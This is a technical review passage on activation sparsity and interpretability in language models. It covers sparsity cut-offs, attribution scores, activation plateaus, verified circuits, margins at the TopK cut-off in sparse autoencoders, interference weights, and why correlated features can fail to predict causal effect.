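A sparsity figure also depends on which matrices it counts. CATS, a method that Je-Yong Lee and others introduced in 2024, zeroes small gate values, which saves computation in only two of the seven matrices. Removing 50% of the gate values therefore gives about 25% sparsity across the whole model, and reaching 40% overall requires removing roughly 80% of them. At 40% overall sparsity, Llama-3-8B's perplexity was 76,000 with CATS and 6.21 with TEAL.

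### Critical sparsity

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) examine how much sparsity different models can tolerate. They define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original performance.

The researchers keep the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to at least a share $p$ of the total for the whole vector, rather than using a fixed cut-off. For example, the entries 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 10. With $p = 0.8$, the rule keeps the first two and zeroes the rest, for a sparsity of 60%. With $p = 0.9$, it keeps three. The researchers applied the rule only to MLPs, lowering $p$ step by step and measuring accuracy on nine tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions and short factual answers.

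The results for the base versions of Google's Gemma 3 models were:

| Model | MLP input | Gate | Neuron activation (gate × up-projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 28.5% | 22.8% | 50.2% |
| 4B | 34.6% | 28.5% | 58.6% |
| 12B | 43.0% | 42.1% | 69.5% |
| 27B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 74.1% |

The product tolerates the most sparsity at every size. This makes sense because a small gate value doesn't guarantee a small activation. But calculating the product requires computing most of the MLP, so using this sparsity to save work requires a separate predictor.

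Larger models tolerate more sparsity, and Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that as models grow, more of their neurons contribute little. The 27B model still needs more neurons in absolute terms, keeping about 5,600 of the 21,504 in each layer, while the 1B model keeps about 3,400 of 6,912. The trend is weaker in Llama 3, where the critical sparsity of neuron activations rises only from 44% at 1B to 52% at 8B.

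Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the 27B model's critical sparsity from 74% to 84% but made no real difference for the 1B model.

The critical sparsity of neuron activations also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that writes a whole text by refining it over many steps, it ranged from 51% on WinoGrande to 83% on PIQA. A cut-off calibrated on one dataset may therefore remove too many activations on another, which is a problem for methods like TEAL.

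In the same model, sparsity stayed near 80% at every step on programming problems, but the overlap between the neurons kept at a given step and those kept at the first step fell quickly, so a neuron that can be ignored at one step may be needed a few steps later.

Very large activations can distort the rule. If one entry is 1,000 and 99 others are 1 each, the large entry makes up 91% of the total. A rule with $p = 0.9$ then drops all 99 others, even if the next layer depends on them. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that such outliers explain some unusually high sparsity in Gemma 3 27B's gates, and warn that they could make cut-offs unstable on unfamiliar text.

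### Why size is a weak criterion

Suppose a matrix with columns $W_i$ receives a vector with entries $x_i$. Setting $x_i$ to zero changes the matrix's output by $x_i W_i$, a vector of length $|x_i|\,\|W_i\|$. Zeroing an entry of 0.1 whose column has length 20 therefore changes the output by 2, while zeroing an entry of 1 whose column has length 0.5 changes it by 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 on the entries would drop the first entry and keep the second, even though the first has four times the effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TEAL has this weakness, but report that selecting entries by size worked well enough in practice.

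One remedy is to rank entries by the product $|x_i|\,\|W_i\|$. If the columns are orthogonal, removing a set $S$ of entries causes a squared error of

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i^2\, \|W_i\|^2,$$

so removing the entries with the smallest products does the least damage to the matrix's output. Real columns overlap, and the errors can then reinforce or cancel one another. The product also ignores what later layers do with the change. As with a head's output norm, a small product limits the direct effect on the logits but not the total effect.

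### Dropping neurons by attribution score

Gradients can capture a neuron's effect on the output through later layers. *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, MLSys 2026) scores each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the next token's log probability. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement activation.

The scores are computed on the intact model, so they can be unreliable for removing thousands of neurons at once. Removing neurons from an early layer changes the activations and gradients in later layers, so a neuron with a low score may become important. Recomputing the scores after pruning each layer would address this, but it takes many more runs.

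Song and colleagues instead estimate how much the dependence between layers can distort the selection. Dropping neuron $i$ can change which neurons have the lowest scores in a later layer. They measure the resulting error as the change in the total score of the neurons dropped there, and show that it lies between 0 and $|a_i|\,\|g\|$, where $g$ is the vector of gradients for all neurons in neuron $i$'s own layer. Measured errors in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, clustered near the middle of this range. They therefore add half the upper bound to each score:

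$$s_i = a_i g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|a_i|\,\|g\|.$$

The correction adds more to the scores of neurons with large activations. Suppose $\|g\| = 2$, and compare a neuron with activation 0.1 and gradient 1 to one with activation 2 and gradient 0.01. The uncorrected scores are 0.1 and 0.02, so the second neuron would be removed first. The correction raises them to 0.2 and 2.02, so the first neuron would be removed first instead.

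Within a layer, $\|g\|$ is the same for every neuron, so the added term is the activation's size times a constant. If the gradients were spread evenly over Phi-2's 10,240 neurons per layer, this term would be about 50 times as large as the original score, and the ranking would be almost the same as ranking by size. But in the experiments, the corrected score performed very differently from ranking by size, so either a few neurons have most of the gradient or the two methods differed in some other way.

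The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The models wrote free-form answers, and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, scored them from 0 to 100. For Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Share of neurons and heads kept | By size | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.76 | 1.71 | 7.97 |
| 40% | 11.97 | 3.59 | 21.66 |
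| 60% | 15.80 | 5.00 | 26.08 |
| 80% | 16.97 | 7.78 | 27.80 |
| 90% | 14.95 | 20.73 | 29.30 |
| 100% | 26.52 | 26.52 | 26.52 |

At every level from 20% to 80%, the score does worse than size without the correction and better with it, so adding gradient information doesn't help by itself.

Song and colleagues report an accuracy loss of less than 5% with 60% of this model switched off. The BLEU score falls from 26.52 to 21.66, which is 4.86 points but 18% of the original score. For Gemma-2B, they claim up to 70% sparsity, at which BLEU falls by about half, from 10.72 to 5.29.

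Keeping 90% of the neurons and heads gives a higher BLEU score than keeping all of them. The corrected score keeps its sign, so neurons that work against the predicted token are among the first removed. These neurons do affect the output, as do the negative edges in the Mary-and-John circuits.

Scores fell more on other tasks. On German-to-English translation with Qwen2.5-7B, the full model scored 48.68. The corrected method scored 40.60 with 90% kept, 28.15 with 80% kept and 0.19 with 50% kept. Selecting by size scored 23.75, 15.82 and 0.36 at the same levels.

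In Phi-2, setting a separate cut-off for each layer, so that every layer kept the same share of neurons, always worked better than using one cut-off for the whole model. Gradients and activations differ so much between layers that the same score can mean different things in different layers.

These results are hard to reconcile with TEAL's. Dropping the smallest 10% lowered Llama-3-8B's BLEU score from 26.52 to 14.95, while TEAL zeroed 25% of the same model's activations and barely changed its perplexity. Song and colleagues switched off whole attention heads and measured MLP neurons by the output of the activation function, which in Llama-3 is the gate, not the product. They also tested generated text, where one early mistake can affect everything after it. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, but neither study tests them separately.

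### Activation plateaus

Instead of removing a small signal by zeroing it, some experiments add a small disturbance to the residual stream. In earlier work, Stefan Heimersheim and others found that the output barely changes until the disturbance reaches a certain size. The range over which the output barely changes is called an activation plateau.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, examined whether the plateau is equally wide in every direction. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and 30 five-token snippets of web text. At layer 2, they rotated the last token's residual stream $a$ towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed:

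$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, a + \sin(\alpha)\, \|a\|\, u.$$

Here $u$ is the unit vector along the part of the chosen direction orthogonal to $a$. Keeping the stream's length fixed separates the effect of direction from that of size. A rotation of 10° moves the stream by about 17% of its length. The researchers then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the stream had moved at the second-to-last layer.

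The test is based on a theory, held by many researchers, that models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each active feature then also produces small activations along many other features' directions. A model that computes with such features has to dampen these small activations without losing the real signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction. If models do this, they should respond more strongly to a push along one feature than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

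For each pair of directions, the researchers found the angle at which the response crossed a set level. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be these angles for the two directions alone, and $\alpha$ the angle for a mixture whose proportions depend on $\varphi$. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

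When $p = 2$, mixtures behave like pure directions after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. Mixtures need a larger perturbation when $p > 2$.

They tested three kinds of candidate feature. Contrastive directions are average activation differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". SAE directions come from a sparse autoencoder, and MELBO directions come from a search for the directions that change later layers most. The controls were random directions, average activation differences between unrelated prompts, and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

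| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The differences are consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, $p = 2.42$ means that an even mixture needs a push only about 6% larger than either direction alone. The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions, for which the average $p$ was also above 2 in five other models. The lower end of the MELBO interval is barely above 2.

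The true effect may be larger, because the tested directions only approximate the model's own features. In a small artificial network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found exponents of 3 to 3.4. The exponents fell to 2.3 to 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features.

They also caution that plateaus may not come from error correction. Training may have made the model robust in a more general way, or later layers may pull unusual activations back towards typical ones. In unpublished preliminary work, they searched for directions with high exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

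### Why tolerating noise doesn't make a small signal inert

A random disturbance is a weak test of any particular signal. In a stream with 3,600 coordinates, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/60 along a given direction. If the output stays the same, this shows only that a very small change in that direction, combined with many changes elsewhere, had no effect. A disturbance of the same length pointing along a feature might still change the output substantially.

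Gemma-2-9B did respond more strongly to feature directions than to random ones. At every angle, pushes along the contrastive directions for wealth and gender moved the later residual stream further than random pushes did on at least 63% of the snippets. Sensitivity, measured by the change in the model's predictions, varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70. If error correction explains the model's tolerance of random noise, the model filters out noise in particular, so this tolerance is not evidence that it also filters out a small learned signal.

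These experiments also push the residual stream towards something new, whereas a cut-off deletes something the model has already computed. This difference matters because a small activation of a feature unrelated to the text could have no effect on the model's output, even if the output depends on small activations of features the text does contain.

The angles in the table's fits are not safe limits either. The set level was half the largest response from the less responsive direction of the pair, and the response was a median over snippets. A push below this level can still change the output noticeably, especially on an unusually sensitive text.

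### Proving that discarded components don't matter

Zeroing and disturbance experiments check only a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues cover a whole continuous region. They join the network to a copy of the circuit and use a verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. To find the circuit, they start with the full network and try removing one component at a time. If the program can prove the bound without that component, they discard it permanently. Otherwise, they put it back.

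The program works out the range of values that each part of the network can take, instead of trying inputs one at a time. The neuron in the toy network computes $\max(0, 10x - 3)$. If $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.25, then $10x - 3$ is between −2 and −0.5, so the neuron stays off and removing it changes nothing. If $x$ can reach 0.35, the neuron's activation can reach 0.5, and removing it can change the logit difference by up to 0.5.

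Hadad and colleagues applied this to small image classifiers. The components were single neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, in the other three networks. The regions consisted of small changes to chosen images. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked sampled inputs instead of requiring a proof, then tested whether the resulting circuits held over the whole region.

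| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Size, sampled | Size, proven | Time for proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Each sampled circuit took less than a second to find on average, so the proofs required thousands of times as much computation. The proven circuits were larger by only 0.7 to 3.3 components on average. The sampled search therefore discarded nearly the right number of components, but the ones it kept usually weren't enough to match the network throughout the region.

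Whether a circuit matches the network also depends on the values that replace the discarded components. In a second experiment, the researchers let these values range over everything the components could produce on inputs from the region. Of the circuits found with zeros or averages as replacements, only 33–63% still matched the network. Proving agreement for all the replacement values took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit.

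As the exclusive-or example showed, a network can sometimes do without two components together but need each one when the other is present. Proving both kinds of agreement together can rule this out. Hadad and colleagues prove that every subset of a set that is safe to discard is also safe to discard, under two conditions. The replacement values must cover at least the whole input region, and any combination of values that the components can take separately must also be possible jointly. The second condition is demanding, because activations computed from the same input are usually correlated.

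Under the same conditions, if removing a set of components from the full network breaks the agreement, every circuit that meets the guarantee must contain at least one member of that set. If the set has only one component, every such circuit must contain it, however small its activation is.

Researchers can't yet get such proofs for large language models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art networks. Checking each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once would take only 144 queries, but for each query the verifier would have to bound two joined copies of a 12-layer transformer. A proof for small changes around chosen examples also wouldn't cover text outside that region.

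## Cut-offs on learned features and on the weights between them

The cut-offs described so far apply to parts of the network's architecture, such as heads, neurons and coordinates of the residual stream. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers first rewrite an activation as a sum of learned features and then attribute the output to those features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) sets nearly all of its features to zero at every token, so it applies a cut-off before attribution starts.

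### How an SAE decides which features are active

An SAE's encoder gives every feature a score $p_j$, a selection rule turns the scores into coefficients $z_j$, and a decoder uses the coefficients to rebuild the residual stream $x$:

$$p = Ex + c, \qquad z = \text{select}(p), \qquad x = b + \sum_j z_j\, g_j + r.$$

Here $c$ and $b$ are constants, $g_j$ is feature $j$'s direction, and $r$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the stream that the selected features do not capture.

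Three selection rules are common. Suppose five features have scores of 0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.20 and −0.10. ReLU keeps every positive score, so four features are active. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and keeps the scores above it; if all the thresholds are 0.3, three features are active. TopK keeps the $k$ largest positive scores, so with $k = 2$ only the first two features are active. Each kept feature's coefficient equals its score, and all other coefficients are zero.

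As a feature's score falls, its coefficient shrinks smoothly to zero under ReLU but jumps to zero under TopK. The third feature, with a score of 0.50, has a coefficient of 0, but its coefficient would be about 0.52 if its score rose just past the second feature's. Under TopK, a feature can also drop out when its own score stays the same, if another feature's score rises above it.

Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examines what happens near this cut-off. A feature's margin is how far its score is from the point where the selection would change, with all other scores held fixed. If $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th largest score, the margin under TopK is

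$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1}, 0) & \text{if feature } j \text{ is selected,} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k, 0) & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the second feature's margin is 0.02 and the third's is −0.02. Some features in the SAEs that Li studied have similarly small margins. Most of these SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token, and the cut-off is typically 6–15% of the largest score, so there are usually unselected features just below it.

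### Attribution graphs that keep the old selection

An attribution graph estimates how changing one feature would change the features at the next layer. It applies the first-order estimate behind attribution patching to SAE features. Each edge weight $W_{ji}$ is the derivative of feature $j$'s score at the later layer with respect to feature $i$'s coefficient at the earlier one. Zeroing feature $i$'s coefficient $u_i$ should change feature $j$'s score by about $-u_i W_{ji}$.

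The usual graph adds these changes to the coefficients of the features already selected and leaves the others at zero. Suppose that zeroing an earlier feature lowers the second score in the example from 0.52 to 0.47 and raises the third from 0.50 to 0.51. The graph predicts that the second coefficient falls by 0.05 and the third stays at zero. In fact, the third feature replaces the second, so the second coefficient falls from 0.52 to zero and the third rises from zero to 0.51.

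Li measures such errors by dividing the length of the prediction's error by the length of the true change in coefficients. This relative error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change. In this example, the graph's prediction has a relative error of 0.95, although it gets both score changes exactly right.

To see how often this happens, Li took five pairs of public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li zeroed each selected feature in the earlier layer. This changed which features were selected in the later layer in 74–89% of cases. Features that entered or left the selection made up 73–84% of the squared change in coefficients, on average. Even reducing a feature by 10% changed the selection in 19–25% of cases.

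Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, selected or not, and then applies the selection rule again. These are the median errors after zeroing one feature:

| SAE pair | Old selection kept | Selecting again |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
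| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| The same model and layers, with ReLU SAEs | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last two rows suggest that the jump at the TopK cut-off causes most of the usual graph's error. With ReLU, some feature crossed zero in 69% of cases, nearly as often as the TopK selection changed, but the crossings accounted for only 5% of the squared change. (The two kinds of SAE also had different training, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.)

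The cut-off has to be recomputed along with the scores, because it is itself one of the scores and changes when they do. When Li applied the cut-off from before the intervention to the new scores, the error on the first pair was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for a full reselection. Both figures pool three strengths of intervention, which is why the second is lower than the 0.121 in the table.

If the computation between the two layers is linear along the intervention, the margin graph gives exactly the right coefficients. Its errors therefore come from non-linearity, and they grow with the size of the intervention. When Li zeroed all 16 selected features together on the first pair, the margin graph had a slightly larger error than the usual graph (0.670 against 0.631). Averaging the gradient along the intervention before reselecting kept the error to 0.124 or less. The margin graph doesn't save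 computation either, because rerunning the model was 3.5 times faster for a typical position on a data-centre GPU. It is useful for showing which features an intervention switches on or off, and why.

Features just below the cut-off also matter when comparing SAEs. Li trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points. By writing one SAE's features as combinations of another's, Li could reproduce 85% of the first SAE's graph, measured by squared size. This fell to 47% when Li used only the features the second SAE had selected. Restoring the tenth of its unselected features nearest the cut-off recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. A tenth is about 1,600 features, roughly fifty times as many as the SAE selects, so not all of them were close to the cut-off. Still, whether a feature is above the cut-off depends partly on the SAE's random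 starting point, not only on the model.

### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the output

Li tested whether more accurate coefficients better predict what the model does next. The task was subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer the verb form that matches the subject. For each intervention on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Li wrote the predicted layer 4 coefficients back into the model, kept the old reconstruction error, and ran the remaining layers. Li then measured the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms.

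Over 4,893 interventions, the usual graph's coefficients predicted the true change with an average error of 0.146 logits. The margin graph's coefficients had an average error of 0.285 logits, larger than the 0.237 error from predicting no change.

The cause is the reconstruction error. In the five-score example, the decoder removes 0.52 of one direction and adds 0.51 of another. If the two directions are perpendicular, the rebuilt stream moves by 0.73, although neither score moved by more than 0.05. The model's real activation makes no such jump, so the reconstruction error has to jump the opposite way. On the public TopK pairs, the part of the rebuilt stream that came from entering and leaving features typically moved 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the real activation did. Li's test held the reconstruction error fixed, so the error could not cancel the excess movement.

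The test, which covered one task and one pair of SAEs, shows that crossing the cut-off mostly changes the SAE's description of the activation, not that the margin graph picks the wrong features. The activation itself changes smoothly, and on an activation plateau the model's output hardly changes. For the same reason, a coefficient of zero means only that the SAE left a feature out. The signal that gave the third feature its score of 0.50 is still in the residual stream, divided between the selected features and the reconstruction error, and later layers can read it.

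### Virtual weights and interference

An attribution graph describes the model's computation on one prompt. A description that held for every prompt would have to come from the network's weights. Multiplying the matrices along a path through the residual stream gives a single number, called a virtual weight, for the connection between two features or between a token and an output. The size of a virtual weight may not be enough to decide whether the connection belongs to one of the model's circuits or can be ignored.

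Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLP's output from its input using 4,096 features. In total, 331 million virtual weights connected the tokens, positions, features and output logits.

The thousands of tokens and features in this model share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so two of them can have a large virtual weight between them just because their directions overlap. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and they use two measurements to find such weights.

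Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the output, whether good or bad. It estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that feeds the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. Suppose the source is active with $s = 1$. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 10% has an effectiveness of 0.18 nats (the unit of the model's loss). A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. The second weight is twice as large and about 22,000 times less effective.

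Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, so it is positive if the weight improves the model's predictions and negative if it harms them. It measures more directly whether a weight belongs to a useful circuit, but it takes far more computation because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the model suppress "utions" so strongly that this weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Its small effect is harmful because it only ever promotes a wrong answer. Ranking by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows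 "IN" more often.

The same prediction shows how a cut-off on each path's contribution could lose the right answer, "E". The direct path from the current token most strongly supported " Mrs", the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". None of them ranked "E" first, but it ranked first overall because all three gave it some support.

In general, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude, so no cut-off on size would separate them. Size can still be informative, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were helpful and pointed to tokens that begin Chinese characters.

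Effectiveness is a better guide than size to which virtual weights can be removed. Removing the least effective 70% of all the virtual weights together raised the loss on held-out text by 0.01 nats, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1 nats. Removing the same shares by size raised the loss much more. Unlike tests that remove one weight at a time, this test would have exposed small effects that add up or weights that compensate for each other, at least for the average prediction.

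But effectiveness has no natural cut-off. The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" spans ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights. The very top of the ranking contains only helpful weights, and in each family of connections the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights are mixed in the middle of the ranking, so a cut-off there keeps some interference and discards some useful connections.

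The 30% of weights that remain after the less compute-intensive pruning number about 99 million, 34 times the original model's parameter count. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only slightly. The most helpful 2.4% of weights accounted for about 90% of the sample's total helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% accounted for 99%. Turner and colleagues didn't test whether a model made of only those weights would work, and they expect weights to interact when many are removed together. They suspect that a better set of features would help more than a better score.

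Any score for weights into features with a threshold should account for weights that are useful because they keep a feature off. For example, one feature in the model fires on newlines in code. Other whitespace tokens contribute about as much input through attention as newlines do, but strong negative weights from those tokens keep the feature below its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, attention contributes 1.5 and a whitespace token contributes −0.8. The total is 0.7, so the feature is off, and an ordinary gradient estimate gives the negative weight a score of zero. Yet removing that weight would switch the feature on with an activation of 1.5. Turner and colleagues therefore recomputed the threshold step exactly when they scored weights into features, so that they would not ignore a weight just because the feature it keeps off is inactive.

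### Strong activation as evidence that a concept is present

Researchers often select features by their activations alone, which can mix up how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires when it does, and how changing it affects the output.

There is good evidence that the strongest activations are the most reliable sign of a concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to labelled concepts such as "person" or "joy". They measured how far each token's activation points along a concept's direction and used these values to decide whether an image or text contained the concept.

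Most tokens that contained a concept had values no higher than unrelated tokens did. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of them exceeded the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. But a small group of very high values stood out, and most images with the concept had at least one. Detection worked best when the cut-off admitted only the top 5–10% of values from tokens with the concept. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on a standard set of photographs, using only the highest value in each image gave an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect.) Averaging over all tokens gave 0.67, and asking the model directly gave 0.69.

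This supports using a high cut-off to detect a concept somewhere in a text or an image, but not treating weaker activations as inert. The best cut-off excluded at least 90% of the tokens that contained the concept, and Goldberg and colleagues didn't remove the weaker activations to see whether the output changed. The result also doesn't carry over to SAE features, where detection was about equally good at every cut-off they tried, possibly because training an SAE already removes most weak activations.

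### Frequent firing and causal effect

How often a feature fires is also a poor guide to its effect. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) scored SAE features by attribution patching and called the highest-scoring ones causal (the top 2% in their main experiments). Across 20 SAEs, the rank correlation between a feature's firing rate and whether it was causal was 0.24. In three of the four types of SAE the correlation was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so rare features were more likely to be causal. In the fourth type, TopK, it was 0.74, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to the selection rule itself.

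The negative correlations are surprising because the score is an average over prompts, and a feature adds nothing to the score on prompts where it doesn't fire. But "causal" here means a high gradient estimate. On a sample of features, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, but only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, so a different intervention might put different features in the causal group.

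The same study found that, in Gemma-2-2B, the score needed to reach the top 2% of features was 20 times lower at layer 23 than at layer 1. A fixed cut-off taken from layer 1 would therefore keep fewer than 2% of the features at layer 23. A percentile cut-off avoids this, but it sets the number of features in advance. It returned 328 causal features in every layer because 328 is 2% of 16,384, the number of features per layer.

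The choice of cut-off also affected the study's main result. As the number of features in the SAE grew 64-fold, the number that ever fired grew 15.6-fold and the number above the cut-off grew only 4.35-fold. With a cut-off a tenth as high, the number above it grew 21.4-fold, and the result failed the robustness check that Sarkar and Deka had set in advance. In a second sweep, reported in their appendix, the number grew 4.0- to 4.7-fold for cut-offs down to a quarter of the original. That is hard to reconcile with the first sweep, in which it grew 12.3-fold at three-tenths of the original cut-off.

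The text used to compute the scores mattered even more. Earlier researchers had identified 56 features that a small Pythia model uses for subject-verb agreement. On agreement prompts, the top 1% of features by score included 24 of the 56, the top 2% included 43 and the top 5% included 55. On general web text, only 4% of the 56 passed the cut-off, so a list of inert features based on that text would have included nearly all the features this task depends on.

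Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, separated activation from effect more directly by comparing features with similar activations. They gave Gemma-2-2B tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and selected the SAE features that fired on at least 90% of a task's examples. They zeroed these features at the last token. As a control, they zeroed random sets of the same size, drawn from other features with a similar firing rate and average strength. They used only examples that the intact model got right, so accuracy started at 100%.

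In a task where the model had to find a trigger word in the prompt and give its label, zeroing nine selected features of a TopK SAE cut accuracy to 18.4%. Zeroing the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. Zeroing the selected features hurt performance more in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the gap was sometimes small. On the copying task with a ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% with the selected features zeroed and 98.3% with the matched ones zeroed.

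The match can't have been exact, because any feature that fired as often and as evenly across prompts would also have been selected. Even so, features with broadly similar firing rates and strengths had very different effects, so neither quantity can replace an intervention. The selected features were also removed as a group, so the result doesn't show how much each one mattered.

### Why correlated features can have no effect

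Another common approach is to look for features whose activations correlate with the behaviour of interest. This can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose two features always have the same activation, and later layers read only the second. Removing the first changes nothing, but both correlate perfectly with the output, so we can't tell them apart from their activations.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Observed activations can't determine the effect of pushing the model in a direction along which those activations never vary. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that a statistical measure of importance ranked first hardly changed this probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised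 it to 0.403, even though zeroing it changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

The experiment compared two ways of predicting how zeroing a single feature would change the answer's log probability. It covered four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks including factual recall and arithmetic. One prediction was a gradient estimate, and the other came from a linear probe, which fits a line relating the feature's activation at the last token to the answer's log probability. Among the ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%.

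The probe scored worse than coin-flipping, partly because many features never fire at the last token, the position the probe uses. It predicted no change for those features, and Guo and colleagues counted each such prediction as a miss. The probe also greatly overestimated the size of steering effects, which come from adding a small amount of a feature's direction. The real effects closely matched the gradient estimate, which was typically only 3–5% as large as the probe's coefficient.

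They also used each method to choose up to ten features per task and measured the effect of zeroing them on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every model and task. The gradient sets also had larger effects than those chosen by the statistical importance measure from the Turkish example in three of the four models, but smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B. Activation statistics can therefore sometimes find influential features, but one can't tell from the statistics alone when they have.

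Even a measured effect may not carry over from one prompt to another. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features consistently pushed the logits in the same direction. The effects of features involved in copying and rule-following were especially variable, as expected if these features help produce whichever word fits the prompt. A cut-off on a feature's average effect on each token's logit could therefore discard a feature that raises the correct token's logit on every prompt, because the correct token varies between prompts.
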